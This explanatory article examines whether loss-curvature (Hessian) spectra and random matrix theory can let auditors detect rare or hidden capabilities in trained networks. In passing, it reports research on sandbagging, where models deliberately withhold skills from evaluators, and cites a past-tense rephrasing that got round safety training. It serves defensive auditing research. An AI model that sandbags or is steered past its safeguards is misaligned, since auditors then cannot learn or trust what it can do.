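# Can loss curvature reveal rarely used and potentially dangerous capabilities in trained networks?

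## Loss curvature, rare skills and why an auditor would connect them

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. After training, anyone who has the weights can shift them slightly and see how the loss changes. Most shifts barely change the loss, but a few raise it sharply. The curvature of the loss in a given direction is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in that direction.

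Researchers have mostly studied loss curvature to train networks faster, but it might also be useful in safety work. If a network has an ability it seldom uses, some of its weights presumably serve that ability, and disturbing them should raise the loss on examples where the ability matters. An auditor might therefore be able to detect a dangerous ability from the curvature without ever having seen the network use it.

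### Why auditors want a signature in the weights

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes audits as structured evaluations that check a system for problematic behaviour and assess whether it meets specific standards. In a capability audit, the auditor tries to establish what a model can do, including what it rarely or never shows in ordinary use. The usual method is behavioural, in which the auditor sets the model tasks and grades the results.

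*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) points out that audits mostly work from pre-defined criteria and so test only for failures that somebody anticipated. Even then, an audit can miss a behaviour it tests for because of how the prompt is worded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense could get round a model's safety training. An auditor who had tried only the present tense would have recorded a refusal.

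*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. The agenda's open problems include inferring the existence of rare or suppressed capabilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory. Measuring loss curvature is a candidate method, since an auditor with white-box access (to the weights, activations and gradients) can compute it.

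In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research. Detecting latent capabilities ranked seventh for promise and drew more responses than any other area, but the study of optimisation and loss landscapes was among the lower-ranked areas. Many ratings came from only a few people, so the order is a rough guide. One concern respondents raised applies directly to curvature: finding an ability that researchers already suspect may be feasible, but finding one that nobody anticipated could be much harder.

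### The Hessian, worked out for two weights

A network with P weights occupies one point in weight space, a space of P dimensions with one axis per weight. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss at that point, one slope per weight. The Hessian is the P-by-P matrix of second derivatives: the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. For a small step d away from the weights w,

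L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd,

where L is the loss, g the gradient and H the Hessian. If training has brought the gradient close to zero, the last term decides what happens. An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix rescales without turning, so that Hv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Along an eigenvector of length one the curvature equals the eigenvalue, and a step of length t changes the loss by ½λt².

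A simple network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and two skills. On news text it outputs w₁ + w₂, and the right answer is 3. On chemistry questions it outputs w₁ − w₂, and the right answer is 1. The loss is half the squared error. Training sets w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, which gives the right answer on both.

If we measure the loss on a set in which 99 examples out of 100 are news and one is chemistry, the Hessian has the rows (1, 0.98) and (0.98, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.98, for the direction in which both weights rise together, and 0.02, for the direction in which w₁ rises while w₂ falls. A step of length 0.1 adds 0.0099 to the loss along the first direction and 0.0001 along the second. The network answers every chemistry question correctly, but the direction its chemistry depends on is 99 times flatter than the one for news.

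### What the spectrum of a real network looks like

A real network has as many eigenvalues as weights, and together they form its spectrum. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reviews measurements across many architectures and finds a persistent pattern. Nearly all the eigenvalues lie in a dense mass called the bulk, mostly near zero, and a visible gap separates the bulk from a few outliers. The pattern also appears in very small networks and in regression, where the network predicts a quantity rather than a class.

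*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight clear outliers among the Hessian eigenvalues of a network that sorts inputs into ten classes. They run from 828.6 down to 20.5, while the median eigenvalue of the bulk is 0.0134. A step along the sharpest direction therefore raises the loss about 62,000 times as much as an equal step along a typical bulk direction. The tenth eigenvalue listed is −1.1, which the paper attributes to noise from estimating curvature on batches of 128 examples. This matters to an auditor because an error of that size could hide a genuine direction with curvature 0.5, even though that is about 37 times the bulk median.

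Random matrix theory, the mathematics of large matrices with random entries, can help analyze such errors. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) models the measured Hessian as the true Hessian plus noise. In this model, the sharp directions of the true loss remain detectable, while the noise hides the others. The detection threshold is the curvature above which a direction can be distinguished from the noise.

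### The Gauss–Newton matrix, the remainder and the Fisher matrix

The loss can bend for two reasons. Moving the weights changes the outputs, and the loss curves as a function of the outputs. The outputs themselves may also curve as functions of the weights. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes the Hessian as the sum of these two parts, each averaged over the examples:

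H = average of JᵀAJ + average of Σⱼ eⱼKⱼ.

In the first average, J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, and A is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. This average is the Gauss–Newton matrix. In the second average, the remainder, eⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to output j, and Kⱼ is the Hessian of that output with respect to the weights. The remainder is zero when the network predicts every example as well as possible, because every eⱼ is then zero.

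A different two-weight network shows the effect of the remainder. Its output is the product w₁w₂, and the loss is again half the squared error. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the output is 2, and the Gauss–Newton matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), with eigenvalues 5 and 0. If the right answer is 2, the error is zero and the Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. If the right answer is 0, the Gauss–Newton matrix stays the same, but the remainder adds 2 to each off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, whose eigenvalues become about 6.8 and −1.8.

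When the loss is convex in the network's outputs, as the usual losses are, the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Martens points out that one example's contribution therefore cannot cancel another's. For an auditor, this means that common examples can dwarf a rare skill's contribution to the Gauss–Newton matrix but cannot subtract from it, as they can in the full Hessian. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which the eigenvalues of both matrices divide into a bulk and outliers.

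Part of the flatness comes from having fewer examples than weights. If a network has P weights and a single output, each example adds at most one direction of curvature to the Gauss–Newton matrix, so N examples leave at least P − N directions exactly flat. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Arjevani finds that the Hessian's large bulk of near-zero eigenvalues persists when the examples far outnumber the weights.

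The Fisher matrix measures how sharply a network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in its weights. To compute it, one draws an answer from the network's own predictions for an input, takes the gradient of that answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and multiplies the gradient by its own transpose. The Fisher matrix is the average of these products over answers and inputs. It equals the Gauss–Newton matrix for squared error and for the usual classification loss, cross-entropy with a softmax (the step that converts raw scores into probabilities), if the softmax is treated as part of the loss. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) states the general condition: the predicted distribution must belong to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal and categorical distributions, and the network's outputs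 must be that distribution's natural parameters.

The "empirical Fisher" uses the answers in the data instead of answers drawn from the network's predictions, and Martens warns that it generally differs from the Fisher matrix. His example has one weight θ and the loss ½θ². The curvature and the Fisher matrix are both 1 everywhere, but the empirical Fisher is θ², which falls to zero where the loss is lowest. An auditor who used the empirical Fisher could therefore miss a skill because the network had mastered it.

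Mastering a skill can also reduce the curvature in the true Gauss–Newton matrix. Under cross-entropy with two possible answers, the entries of A have size q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the network gives to one of them. This size is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.0099 at q = 0.99. A network that performs a skill with near certainty will therefore show less curvature for it than a less certain one, unless its outputs also grow more sensitive to the weights.

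### Curvature belongs to the weights and the examples together

It is tempting to speak of the curvature of a network as though it were a fixed property like the number of layers. But the loss is an average over examples, and so is its Hessian. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) defines both the loss and the Hessian for a dataset that can be any collection of data points, from the full training set to a small batch. The news-and-chemistry network from above has a different Hessian on each set, with the weights fixed at 2 and 1 throughout:

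| Examples measured | Rows of the Hessian | Curvature as both weights rise | Curvature as w₁ rises and w₂ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| News only | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Chemistry only | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 99% news, 1% chemistry | (1, 0.98) and (0.98, 1) | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Half news, half chemistry | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The loss is perfectly flat along the chemistry direction when measured only on news, and more news or more precision would not reveal that direction. It is the only direction along which the loss curves when measured on chemistry questions. The same holds for a language model, although its skills share weights and their directions overlap. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) proposes using the spectrum to flag domain shift, a change in the kind of data a model receives. This proposal makes sense only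 because the spectrum depends on the data.

Measuring curvature doesn't require the model to write an answer, but it does require examples, and somebody has to choose them. The auditor is therefore still partly limited by what people think to test, a limit that a signature in the weights had seemed to remove.

### Three ways for a skill to be rare

A skill is rare only relative to a stated set of examples. Its frequency p is the share of those examples on which the network uses the skill. In the toy network, chemistry has p = 0.01 on the mixed set, p = 1 on the chemistry questions and p = 0 on news. "Rare" can describe three different situations.

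The skill may be rare in the training data, in which case the network had few chances to learn it and may have learned it poorly or not at all. If an auditor measures curvature on a representative sample of that data, p will be small, and the auditor will have to distinguish a skill that leaves only a faint trace in the curvature from one the network never learned.

The skill may instead be rare in the audit data. A model trained on thousands of chemistry papers could be competent in chemistry, while the auditor measures its loss on encyclopaedia articles. Here p is small because of the text the auditor chose, and adding chemistry examples would raise it. An auditor who suspects chemistry can do this, but it doesn't help with subjects the auditor hasn't thought of.

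Or the model may withhold the skill, which researchers call sandbagging. It then does not apply what it knows, so p can be close to zero even when the auditor has examples that plainly call for the skill. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those using their outside behaviour, their internals and further training. The second team could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was prone to false alarms. The quick recovery suggests that the withheld skill was still in the weights and needed little training to bring out. The experiment did not address whether a withheld skill produces curvature in the loss before that training.

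### From a trace to a named skill

Whether curvature can expose a rare skill is two questions. The first is whether the skill produces an outlier at all. In the toy network, that depends on p, chemistry's share of the examples. Chemistry's curvature falls from 2 when it makes up all the examples to 0.02 when it makes up one in a hundred. In a real network, the answer also depends on the noise in the measurement and on how sharply the loss curves on inputs where the network uses the skill.

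The other form of the question is whether anyone could tell what the outlier stands for. An outlier comes with an eigenvector, which is an unlabeled list of P weight changes. Sometimes even the list is ambiguous. On the half-and-half set in the table, both eigenvalues equal 1, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. The Hessian reflects both skills at full strength but contains nothing to distinguish news from chemistry.

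Outliers also don't always correspond to skills. In Arjevani's regression example, where the network learns a single task, the number of outliers grows with the number of input dimensions. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) finds another source of outliers in a mathematical model that treats a network as a product of L weight matrices, one per layer. Every layer contributes to the curvature along directions in the dominant group, but only one layer contributes along each direction in the next group. When the contributions are of similar size, the dominant eigenvalues are about L times larger than the others, and this gap comes from the number of layers.

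## When a signal stands out from random noise

A direction of curvature must be strong enough to be detected despite the errors in a measured Hessian. Mathematicians know exactly how strong a signal must be in a simple model that adds one direction of real signal, called a spike, to a symmetric matrix of pure noise. The task is to determine from the sum alone whether the spike is there and which way it points.

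### The spectrum of pure noise

Let W be an n × n symmetric matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s/√n. If n = 10,000 and s = 1, a typical entry has size about 0.01, but a typical eigenvalue has size about 1. This is because the squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix have the same sum as its squared entries, which here is about n² × s²/n = ns². The average squared eigenvalue is therefore about s², so a typical eigenvalue has size about s.

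As n grows, the histogram of the eigenvalues approaches a fixed shape, known as the semicircle law. Its height at x is √(4s² − x²)/(2πs²) for x between −2s and 2s, and zero elsewhere. For large n, noise with s = 1 produces a top eigenvalue close to 2, even when the matrix entries are only around 0.01, so a top eigenvalue of 2 is not by itself evidence of hidden structure.

### Adding one direction of signal

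Now pick a direction u, a list of n numbers with length one, and add it to the noise with strength λ:

M = W + λuuᵀ.

Without the noise, M would have one eigenvalue equal to λ, with eigenvector u, and all its other eigenvalues would be zero. With the noise, the spike is too small to see in any single entry if u is spread evenly over the coordinates. For example, when λ = 1 and n = 10,000, the spike changes each entry by about 0.0001, while the noise is about 0.01. But the spike's small changes all line up along u, unlike the noise.

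Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, give a general theorem that covers this case. For large n:

- If λ > s, the top eigenvalue of M is λ + s²/λ, and its eigenvector v has squared overlap 1 − s²/λ² with u.
- If λ ≤ s, the top eigenvalue is 2s, just as for pure noise, and the squared overlap is 0.

The squared overlap is (u·v)², the squared cosine of the angle between the true direction and the measured one. The detection threshold is therefore λ = s. With s = 1 the formulas give:

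| Spike strength λ | Top eigenvalue | Squared overlap | Angle between v and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 0 | 90° |
| 1.25 | 2.05 | 0.36 | 53° |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 30° |
| 5 | 5.20 | 0.96 | 12° |

A spike can be strong enough to detect but too weak for its direction to be estimated accurately. At λ = 1.25, for example, the top eigenvalue is a genuine outlier, but its eigenvector is more noise than signal. The top eigenvalue also overstates the spike's strength, by 64% at λ = 1.25 and by 4% at λ = 5. Anyone who knows s can correct for this by solving the formula for λ. An outlier at 2.5, for instance, implies a spike of strength 2.

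The theorem extends to any fixed number of spikes. Each spike above the threshold produces its own outlier, and if the spikes differ in strength, each outlier's eigenvector has no overlap with the directions of the other spikes. Negative spikes behave the same way at the bottom of the spectrum. The threshold for a new spike is the same even if the noise matrix already has a few outliers.

### Where the threshold comes from

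The derivation is short. Suppose M has an eigenvector v whose eigenvalue z lies above every eigenvalue of W. Then Wv + λ(u·v)u = zv, which rearranges to

v = λ(u·v)(zI − W)⁻¹u,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ and cancelling u·v leaves

1/λ = Σₖ uₖ²/(z − μₖ).

Here μₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of W, and uₖ is the component of u along the matching eigenvector. So far everything is exact. The next step relies on the assumption that u has no relation to the eigenvectors of the noise. Each uₖ² is then 1/n on average, and the sum is close to the average of 1/(z − μ) over the semicircle, which is

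G(z) = (z − √(z² − 4s²))/(2s²).

A top eigenvalue outside the bulk must therefore solve G(z) = 1/λ. At the edge of the bulk, where z = 2s, G equals 1/s, and it falls towards zero as z increases. If λ is less than s, then 1/λ is larger than any value G takes outside the bulk, so there is no solution and no outlier. If λ is greater than s, there is exactly one solution, z = λ + s²/λ. (This formula still gives a number when λ is less than s, such as 2.05 for λ = 0.8 and s = 1, but that number does not solve the original equation.) The same reasoning gives the squared overlap as −1/(λ²G′(z)), where G′ is the slope of G, which simplifies to 1 − s²/λ².

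It may seem odd that the threshold is s when noise alone reaches 2s. One would expect a spike to need a strength of 2s before it could stick out. It needs only half of that because the top eigenvector can lean away from u to pick up some of the noise as well. Multiplying u by W gives a vector of length about s, nearly perpendicular to u. Call its direction w₁. Multiplying w₁ by W gives s times u plus s times a new perpendicular direction w₂, and so on. One can check that the top eigenvector is proportional to

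u + (s/λ)w₁ + (s/λ)²w₂ + …

The first step away from u raises the eigenvalue from λ to λ + s²/λ. At λ = s this equals 2s, the edge of the bulk. The series also explains why the eigenvector loses the direction of u. Above the threshold the terms of the series shrink, so u keeps a fixed share of the eigenvector. At or below the threshold the terms don't shrink, and the share of u vanishes among thousands of noise directions.

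### The version for covariance matrices

A matrix that cannot have negative eigenvalues, such as a covariance matrix or a network's Gauss–Newton matrix, needs a different model from the semicircle. Suppose we take m samples of n quantities, each of which is independent noise with variance σ². The true variance is σ² in every direction, but the eigenvalues of the measured covariance matrix spread between σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)², where c = n/m. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their density at x between these limits, a and b, as √((b − x)(x − a))/(2πσ²cx). If there are fewer samples than quantities, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the rest lie between a and b.

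A spike here is a direction whose true variance ℓ is larger than σ². It produces an outlier if ℓ > σ²(1 + √c), and the outlier then sits at ℓ(1 + cσ²/(ℓ − σ²)). The following figures are for 1,000 quantities with σ² = 1 and one direction of variance 3:

| Samples | c | Range of the noise | Top eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 1 to 9, and zeros | 9.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
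| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 3.38 | 0.83 |

The direction has three times the variance of any other, but the top eigenvalue doesn't reveal it with 250 samples. It would do so only if the excess variance ℓ − σ² were larger than σ²√(n/m), so detecting an excess half as large takes four times as many samples.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), and researchers now call the sudden appearance of the outlier the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. They conjectured that real-valued data had the same threshold, but wrote that they had no intuitive reason for its value. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) credits Baik and Silverstein with proving the real-valued case in 2006. The derivation above, which Benaych-Georges and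 Nadakuditi published later, explains the threshold's value.

### Fluctuations at finite size

These results are exact only in the limit of infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix of pure noise, the top eigenvalue varies between draws, averaging slightly below 2s. After rescaling, it follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which has a longer tail on the right than on the left. For real symmetric noise, the top eigenvalue has a mean of about s(2 − 1.21n^(−2/3)) and a standard deviation of about 1.27sn^(−2/3).

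The earlier spike with λ = 1.25 and s = 1 should produce an outlier at 2.05. When n = 1,000, the top eigenvalue of pure noise averages 1.988 with a standard deviation of 0.013, so an outlier at 2.05 is about five standard deviations away and hard to dismiss. When n = 100, the mean is 1.94 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so 2.05 is less than two standard deviations away and unremarkable. The outlier's own position also varies. Baik and colleagues found for covariance matrices that once the top eigenvalue separates from the bulk, its fluctuations become Gaussian (for a single spike) and shrink more slowly with size, in proportion to m^(−1/2) instead of m^(−2/3).

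In practice the sharp threshold is therefore a narrow band. The distance from the edge of the bulk to the outlier is (λ − s)²/λ, which is tiny when λ is only just above s. This distance is similar to the size of the noise fluctuations when λ exceeds s by a fraction of roughly n^(−1/3), which is 10% for n = 1,000 and 0.1% for n = one billion. If a matrix of the larger size follows the model, whether the signal stands out depends almost entirely on whether λ is larger than s.

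### What can still be found below the threshold

Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector are useless for finding the spike, but a test that uses the other n − 1 eigenvalues or all n² matrix entries might find it. For Gaussian noise, Perry and colleagues examine whether any such test is reliable, meaning that its chances of a false alarm and of a miss both go to zero as the matrix grows.

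No such test exists that uses only the eigenvalues, whatever the spike looks like. Rotating a matrix of Gaussian noise gives a statistically identical matrix, so the distribution of the sum's eigenvalues depends on the spike's strength but not its direction. A test based only on the eigenvalues therefore can't use any special structure in u.

The result is stronger if u is equally likely to point in any direction, because then no reliable test exists, even one that uses every entry and has unlimited computing time. The proof uses the ratio of a matrix's probability with the spike to its probability without it. A reliable test would require the mean square of this ratio, taken over matrices of pure noise, to grow without limit. When s = 1 and λ is below 1, the mean square instead converges to 1/√(1 − λ²).

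Perry and colleagues also use this number to calculate a limit on how well any test can detect the spike. For λ = 0.8 the number is 1.67, and their inequality then implies that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the spike at most about 23% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A simple test is to add up the diagonal entries. The spike raises this sum by 0.8, while noise alone makes it vary with a standard deviation of 1.41, so at the same false-alarm rate this test detects the spike about 14% of the time. For an auditor, a positive result from a test with a detection rate between 14% and 23% would be weak evidence at best.

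The spike is still in the matrix. Someone who already knows the direction u can compute uᵀMu, which equals λ plus noise with a standard deviation of only s√(2/n). With n = 1,000 and s = 1 this is 0.045, so a spike of 0.8 stands out by 18 standard deviations. A long list of candidate directions that includes u would also be enough, because the largest value that noise produces among K candidates is at most about 2s√(ln K/n), which is 0.24 for a million candidates. The noise prevents someone from finding the direction only if they have no idea where to look.

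Sparse spikes fall between these two cases. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the entries of u are nonzero, all of the same size, with unknown positions and signs. The number of candidates is then finite, so in principle one could try them all, and the bound just given shows when this helps. If ρ is 0.01 and n is 1,000, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ candidates. Searching them all could detect spikes down to about half the usual threshold, but there are too many to search in practice. As ρ rises, the number of candidates grows and the advantage shrinks, until this argument gives no improvement at about ρ = 0.054.

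More refined methods extend the range in which detection below the threshold is possible in principle to about ρ = 0.09. Perry and colleagues also report a conjecture that no algorithm with a practical running time can detect or recover such a spike below the threshold, however small the fixed fraction ρ is. If this is right, a signal confined to a small share of the coordinates could be detectable in principle but not in practice.

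The type of noise also matters, and Gaussian noise is the hardest case. For other kinds, the top eigenvalue of M has the same threshold as before, but one can do better by first applying the right function, −p′/p, to every entry, where p is the probability density of the noise. This lowers the threshold from s to s/√F, where F equals 1 for Gaussian noise and is larger for any other smooth noise of the same variance. In one of the paper's examples, with n = 1,200, a spike of strength 0.9 and noise concentrated around two values, an outlier appears only after the transformation. The method requires knowing the noise distribution and having every entry of the matrix, which would be impractical for a Hessian with a row for each of a billion weights.

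### The same transition in the Hessians of simple learning problems

In a learning problem, the spike has to come from the data rather than being added by hand, as it was in the models so far. Several recent papers study when it appears in the Hessian, usually for phase retrieval, in which the learner tries to recover a hidden vector from the squared sizes of its projections onto random vectors. Squaring removes the signs of the projections, which makes the loss non-convex. The number of examples per dimension plays the role of λ/s.

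*Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) computes the Hessian at random weights, before any training. A small network with p hidden units must learn a rule defined by a similar network with p* hidden units. When there are few examples per dimension, no eigenvector is related to the rule. Above a critical number of examples per dimension, an outlier eigenvalue appears at the bottom of the spectrum, and its eigenvector partly aligns with the rule. Making the learning network larger generally reduces the data required. For very large p, the critical number is (a + 1)p*/2, where a is a constant in the loss that stops examples with very small outputs from dominating. As a approaches zero, this falls to p*/2, the theoretical minimum for recovering anything about the rule.

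They also find that the transition is sometimes abrupt, with the overlap jumping from zero to a sizeable value. The formula −1/(λ²G′(z)) suggests why. In the semicircle model, the slope of G is infinite at the edge of the bulk, so the overlap starts from zero. If the bulk thins out much more gradually, the slope at the edge is finite and the overlap starts above zero. In these cases the infinite-size theory is inaccurate for finite matrices. The outermost noise eigenvalue falls short of the theoretical edge by about 1/log N, where N is the dimension of the problem, compared with about N^(−2/3) when the edge is sharp. For a million dimensions, the gap is about 0.07 with a gradual edge and 0.0001 with a sharp one. The outlier can therefore be visible with noticeably less data than the theory predicts.

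Random weights are convenient because they do not depend on the data. Trained weights do, because gradient descent adjusts them using the same examples that are then used to measure the Hessian. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) handle this dependence rigorously for two-layer networks after a fixed number of training steps. They too find a critical amount of data, above which the Hessian has a negative outlier eigenvalue. Its eigenvector has a lasting overlap with the part of the rule that the first training steps miss, whereas no eigenvector has such an overlap when there is less data.

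For phase retrieval with a single neuron, the estimated critical amount of data for an outlier to appear in the Hessian is about 6.0 examples per dimension, and simulations in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions agree. The best known spectral method, which uses the top eigenvector of a different matrix built from the same data, needs only 0.5. Between 0.5 and 6 examples per dimension, that method can find the hidden direction even though the Hessian has no outlier, so a missing outlier is weak evidence that the signal is missing from the data.

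Montanari and Wang also connect the transition to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples first and does well on new ones only much later. They attribute the delay to the time gradient descent takes to move along the direction of the negative outlier. Their proof covers the Hessian's spectrum, while the link to later training rests on a heuristic argument supported by simulations.

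*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) studies the points where training gets stuck. With enough data, the Hessian at typical bad minima of the phase-retrieval loss gains a negative outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the hidden vector, so these points stop being minima and training can escape. In 512 dimensions, the predicted amount of data agrees well with the amount at which gradient descent starts to succeed when it begins with no information about the hidden vector. The agreement is looser when it begins with some. The derivation has the rigour usual in theoretical physics but is not a full proof.

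The outliers in these three papers lie at the bottom of the spectrum and mark directions that the network has yet to learn. An auditor would be looking for a skill that the network has already mastered, which should give positive curvature instead. The mathematics of the threshold is much the same at either end of the spectrum, but these results are not detections of an existing skill.

The assumption that the spike is independent of the noise is also questionable. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) studies weight matrices, not Hessians, and points out that the directions a network learns depend on its initial random weights. The paper extends the theory to allow for this, and the extended theory accurately describes the few outliers that appear in image classifiers trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. It is less accurate for tasks with many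 possible outputs, such as language modelling or classification with many classes. For these tasks, training reshapes the whole bulk, so a model with a few spikes on top of unchanged noise no longer fits.

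## How common a skill must be before its curvature shows

To apply the detection threshold to a real network, an auditor needs to know how large the noise in its measured Hessian is and how strong a spike a rare skill adds. The noise arises because the auditor can average the loss over only B examples, rather than all the text the model might be given, and a different B examples would give a slightly different Hessian.

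In *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020) calculated how large this difference should be. They wanted to know how fast one can safely train a network on small batches of examples, but their model applies to any Hessian measured on a sample.

### The noise in a Hessian measured on B examples

Take a single entry of the Hessian. Its value varies from one example to the next with standard deviation σ, so its average over B independent examples varies with standard deviation σ/√B. The measured Hessian is therefore the true Hessian (the average over everything the source of examples could produce) plus a symmetric P × P matrix of errors of this size. In an n × n matrix, errors of size s/√n have eigenvalues between −2s and 2s. Setting n = P and s/√P = σ/√B gives

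s = σ√(P/B).

The threshold theorem and its overlap formula then still apply. A true eigenvalue λ produces an outlier, at λ + s²/λ, only if λ is larger than s. Quadrupling the number of examples halves s.

An auditor can estimate s without writing out the P² entries of the Hessian. The auditor picks a random vector of length one, multiplies it by the Hessian of a single example and by the full Hessian, and subtracts one result from the other. The squared length of the difference, averaged over examples and vectors, is Pσ², and dividing by B gives s². Granziol and colleagues estimate the noise in roughly this way. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

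Under the formula, a network with 100 times the weights needs 100 times the examples only if σ stays the same, and it probably doesn't. In *HessFormer*, a study of large language models, Granziol (2025) argues similarly that σ must depend on P for numerical errors, because with billions of weights, errors of a fixed size per entry would spread the eigenvalues too widely.

If the auditor cares only about one fixed dataset of N examples, the scale of the sampling noise is instead σ√(P/B − P/N), which is zero when the auditor measures the whole dataset (B = N). However, the dataset is still only a sample of what people might ask of the model.

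### What the model assumes

The model requires the true Hessian to have low rank, meaning that all but a few of its eigenvalues are zero. The errors in different entries must be only weakly dependent, so that knowing all but one of them gives almost no information about the likely size of the last. The average variance of the errors must also be about the same in every row of the matrix.

The conditions on the errors give the noise a semicircular spectrum but do not guarantee the threshold. Granziol and Baskerville (2020), in *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning*, state the overlap formula for the true Hessian but prove it only for noise with independent entries. They expect the general principle, that only sharp directions survive sampling, to hold much more widely.

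Granziol and colleagues bound the rank by counting neurons. For VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, their bound is about 580,000 for 16 million weights, so at least 96% of the eigenvalues should be zero. However, the derivation considers the loss on one example at a time, and averaging over many examples can raise the rank. Measurements of VGG-16 and a 110-layer network are better evidence of low rank, because they show that almost all of the eigenvalues are extremely close to zero.

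The eigenvalues near zero may not be exactly zero, though. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) finds that the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix follow a power law from about the 100,000th to the 10-millionth, and that the same law holds for every batch size used in training. Granziol could not determine whether the flat directions of large language models are exactly flat, because their eigenvalues were too close to the limits of numerical precision. If these small eigenvalues reflect real curvature, the curvature from a rare skill has to stand out from it as well as from noise.

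Granziol and colleagues give a second theorem, for the Gauss–Newton matrix, based on the Marchenko–Pastur law. Its printed threshold contains P/B but should contain √(P/B), as in the standard result for covariance matrices. Suppose each example contributes P independent slopes with variance τ². An off-diagonal entry of one example's matrix then has standard deviation τ², so τ² takes the place of σ. By the standard formulas, the threshold for a spike's extra curvature λ is τ²√(P/B), which is s again. The outlier is also as far from the edge of the bulk as before, because both move up by τ²(1 + P/B).

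The measured eigenvector is less accurate, however. Its squared overlap with the true direction is the semicircle model's value divided by 1 + Pτ²/(Bλ). With P = 1,000,000 weights, B = 10,000 examples, τ² = 0.1 and λ = 5, the divisor is 3, and the overlap falls from 0.96 to 0.32. The measured eigenvector must be a combination of the 10,000 examples' gradients, which span only 1% of the million dimensions. An auditor could therefore be sure that an outlier existed but have a poor idea of which weights it involved.

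### From the frequency of a skill to the strength of its spike

Granziol and colleagues do not discuss skills, so the next step is an extension of their model and not one of their results. Suppose a share p of the examples use a certain skill. The true Hessian is then a weighted average,

H = (1 − p)H₀ + pH₁,

where H₀ is the Hessian on ordinary examples and H₁ is the Hessian on examples that use the skill. Let h be the largest eigenvalue of H₁, and u its eigenvector. If the loss on ordinary examples is flat along u, then H₀u = 0 and

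Hu = p·h·u.

The skill therefore adds a spike of strength p·h. (In the toy network that answered news and chemistry questions, chemistry had h = 2 and p = 0.01, and its eigenvalue on the mixed set was 0.02.) The spike produces an outlier only if p·h is larger than s, which means that

B > Pσ²/(p·h)².

Halving the frequency of the skill quadruples the number of examples needed.

Suppose a network has a million weights and σ = 0.1, so that s = 1 when B = 10,000, and a skill has h = 50. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any particular network.

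| Frequency p | Spike p·h | Outlier with 10,000 examples? | Examples needed | Uses of the skill among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only skill examples) | 50 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 5 | Yes | 400 | 40 |
| 1/100 | 0.5 | No | 40,000 | 400 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.05 | No | 4 million | 4,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.00005 | No | 4 trillion | 4 million |

When one example in 10 uses the skill, the outlier eigenvalue is 5.2, clearly above the noise, which ends at 2. When one example in 1,000 uses it, the top eigenvalue is 2 whether or not the network has the skill. The 10,000 examples then include about ten uses of the skill, but the auditor would need 4 million examples to see an outlier.

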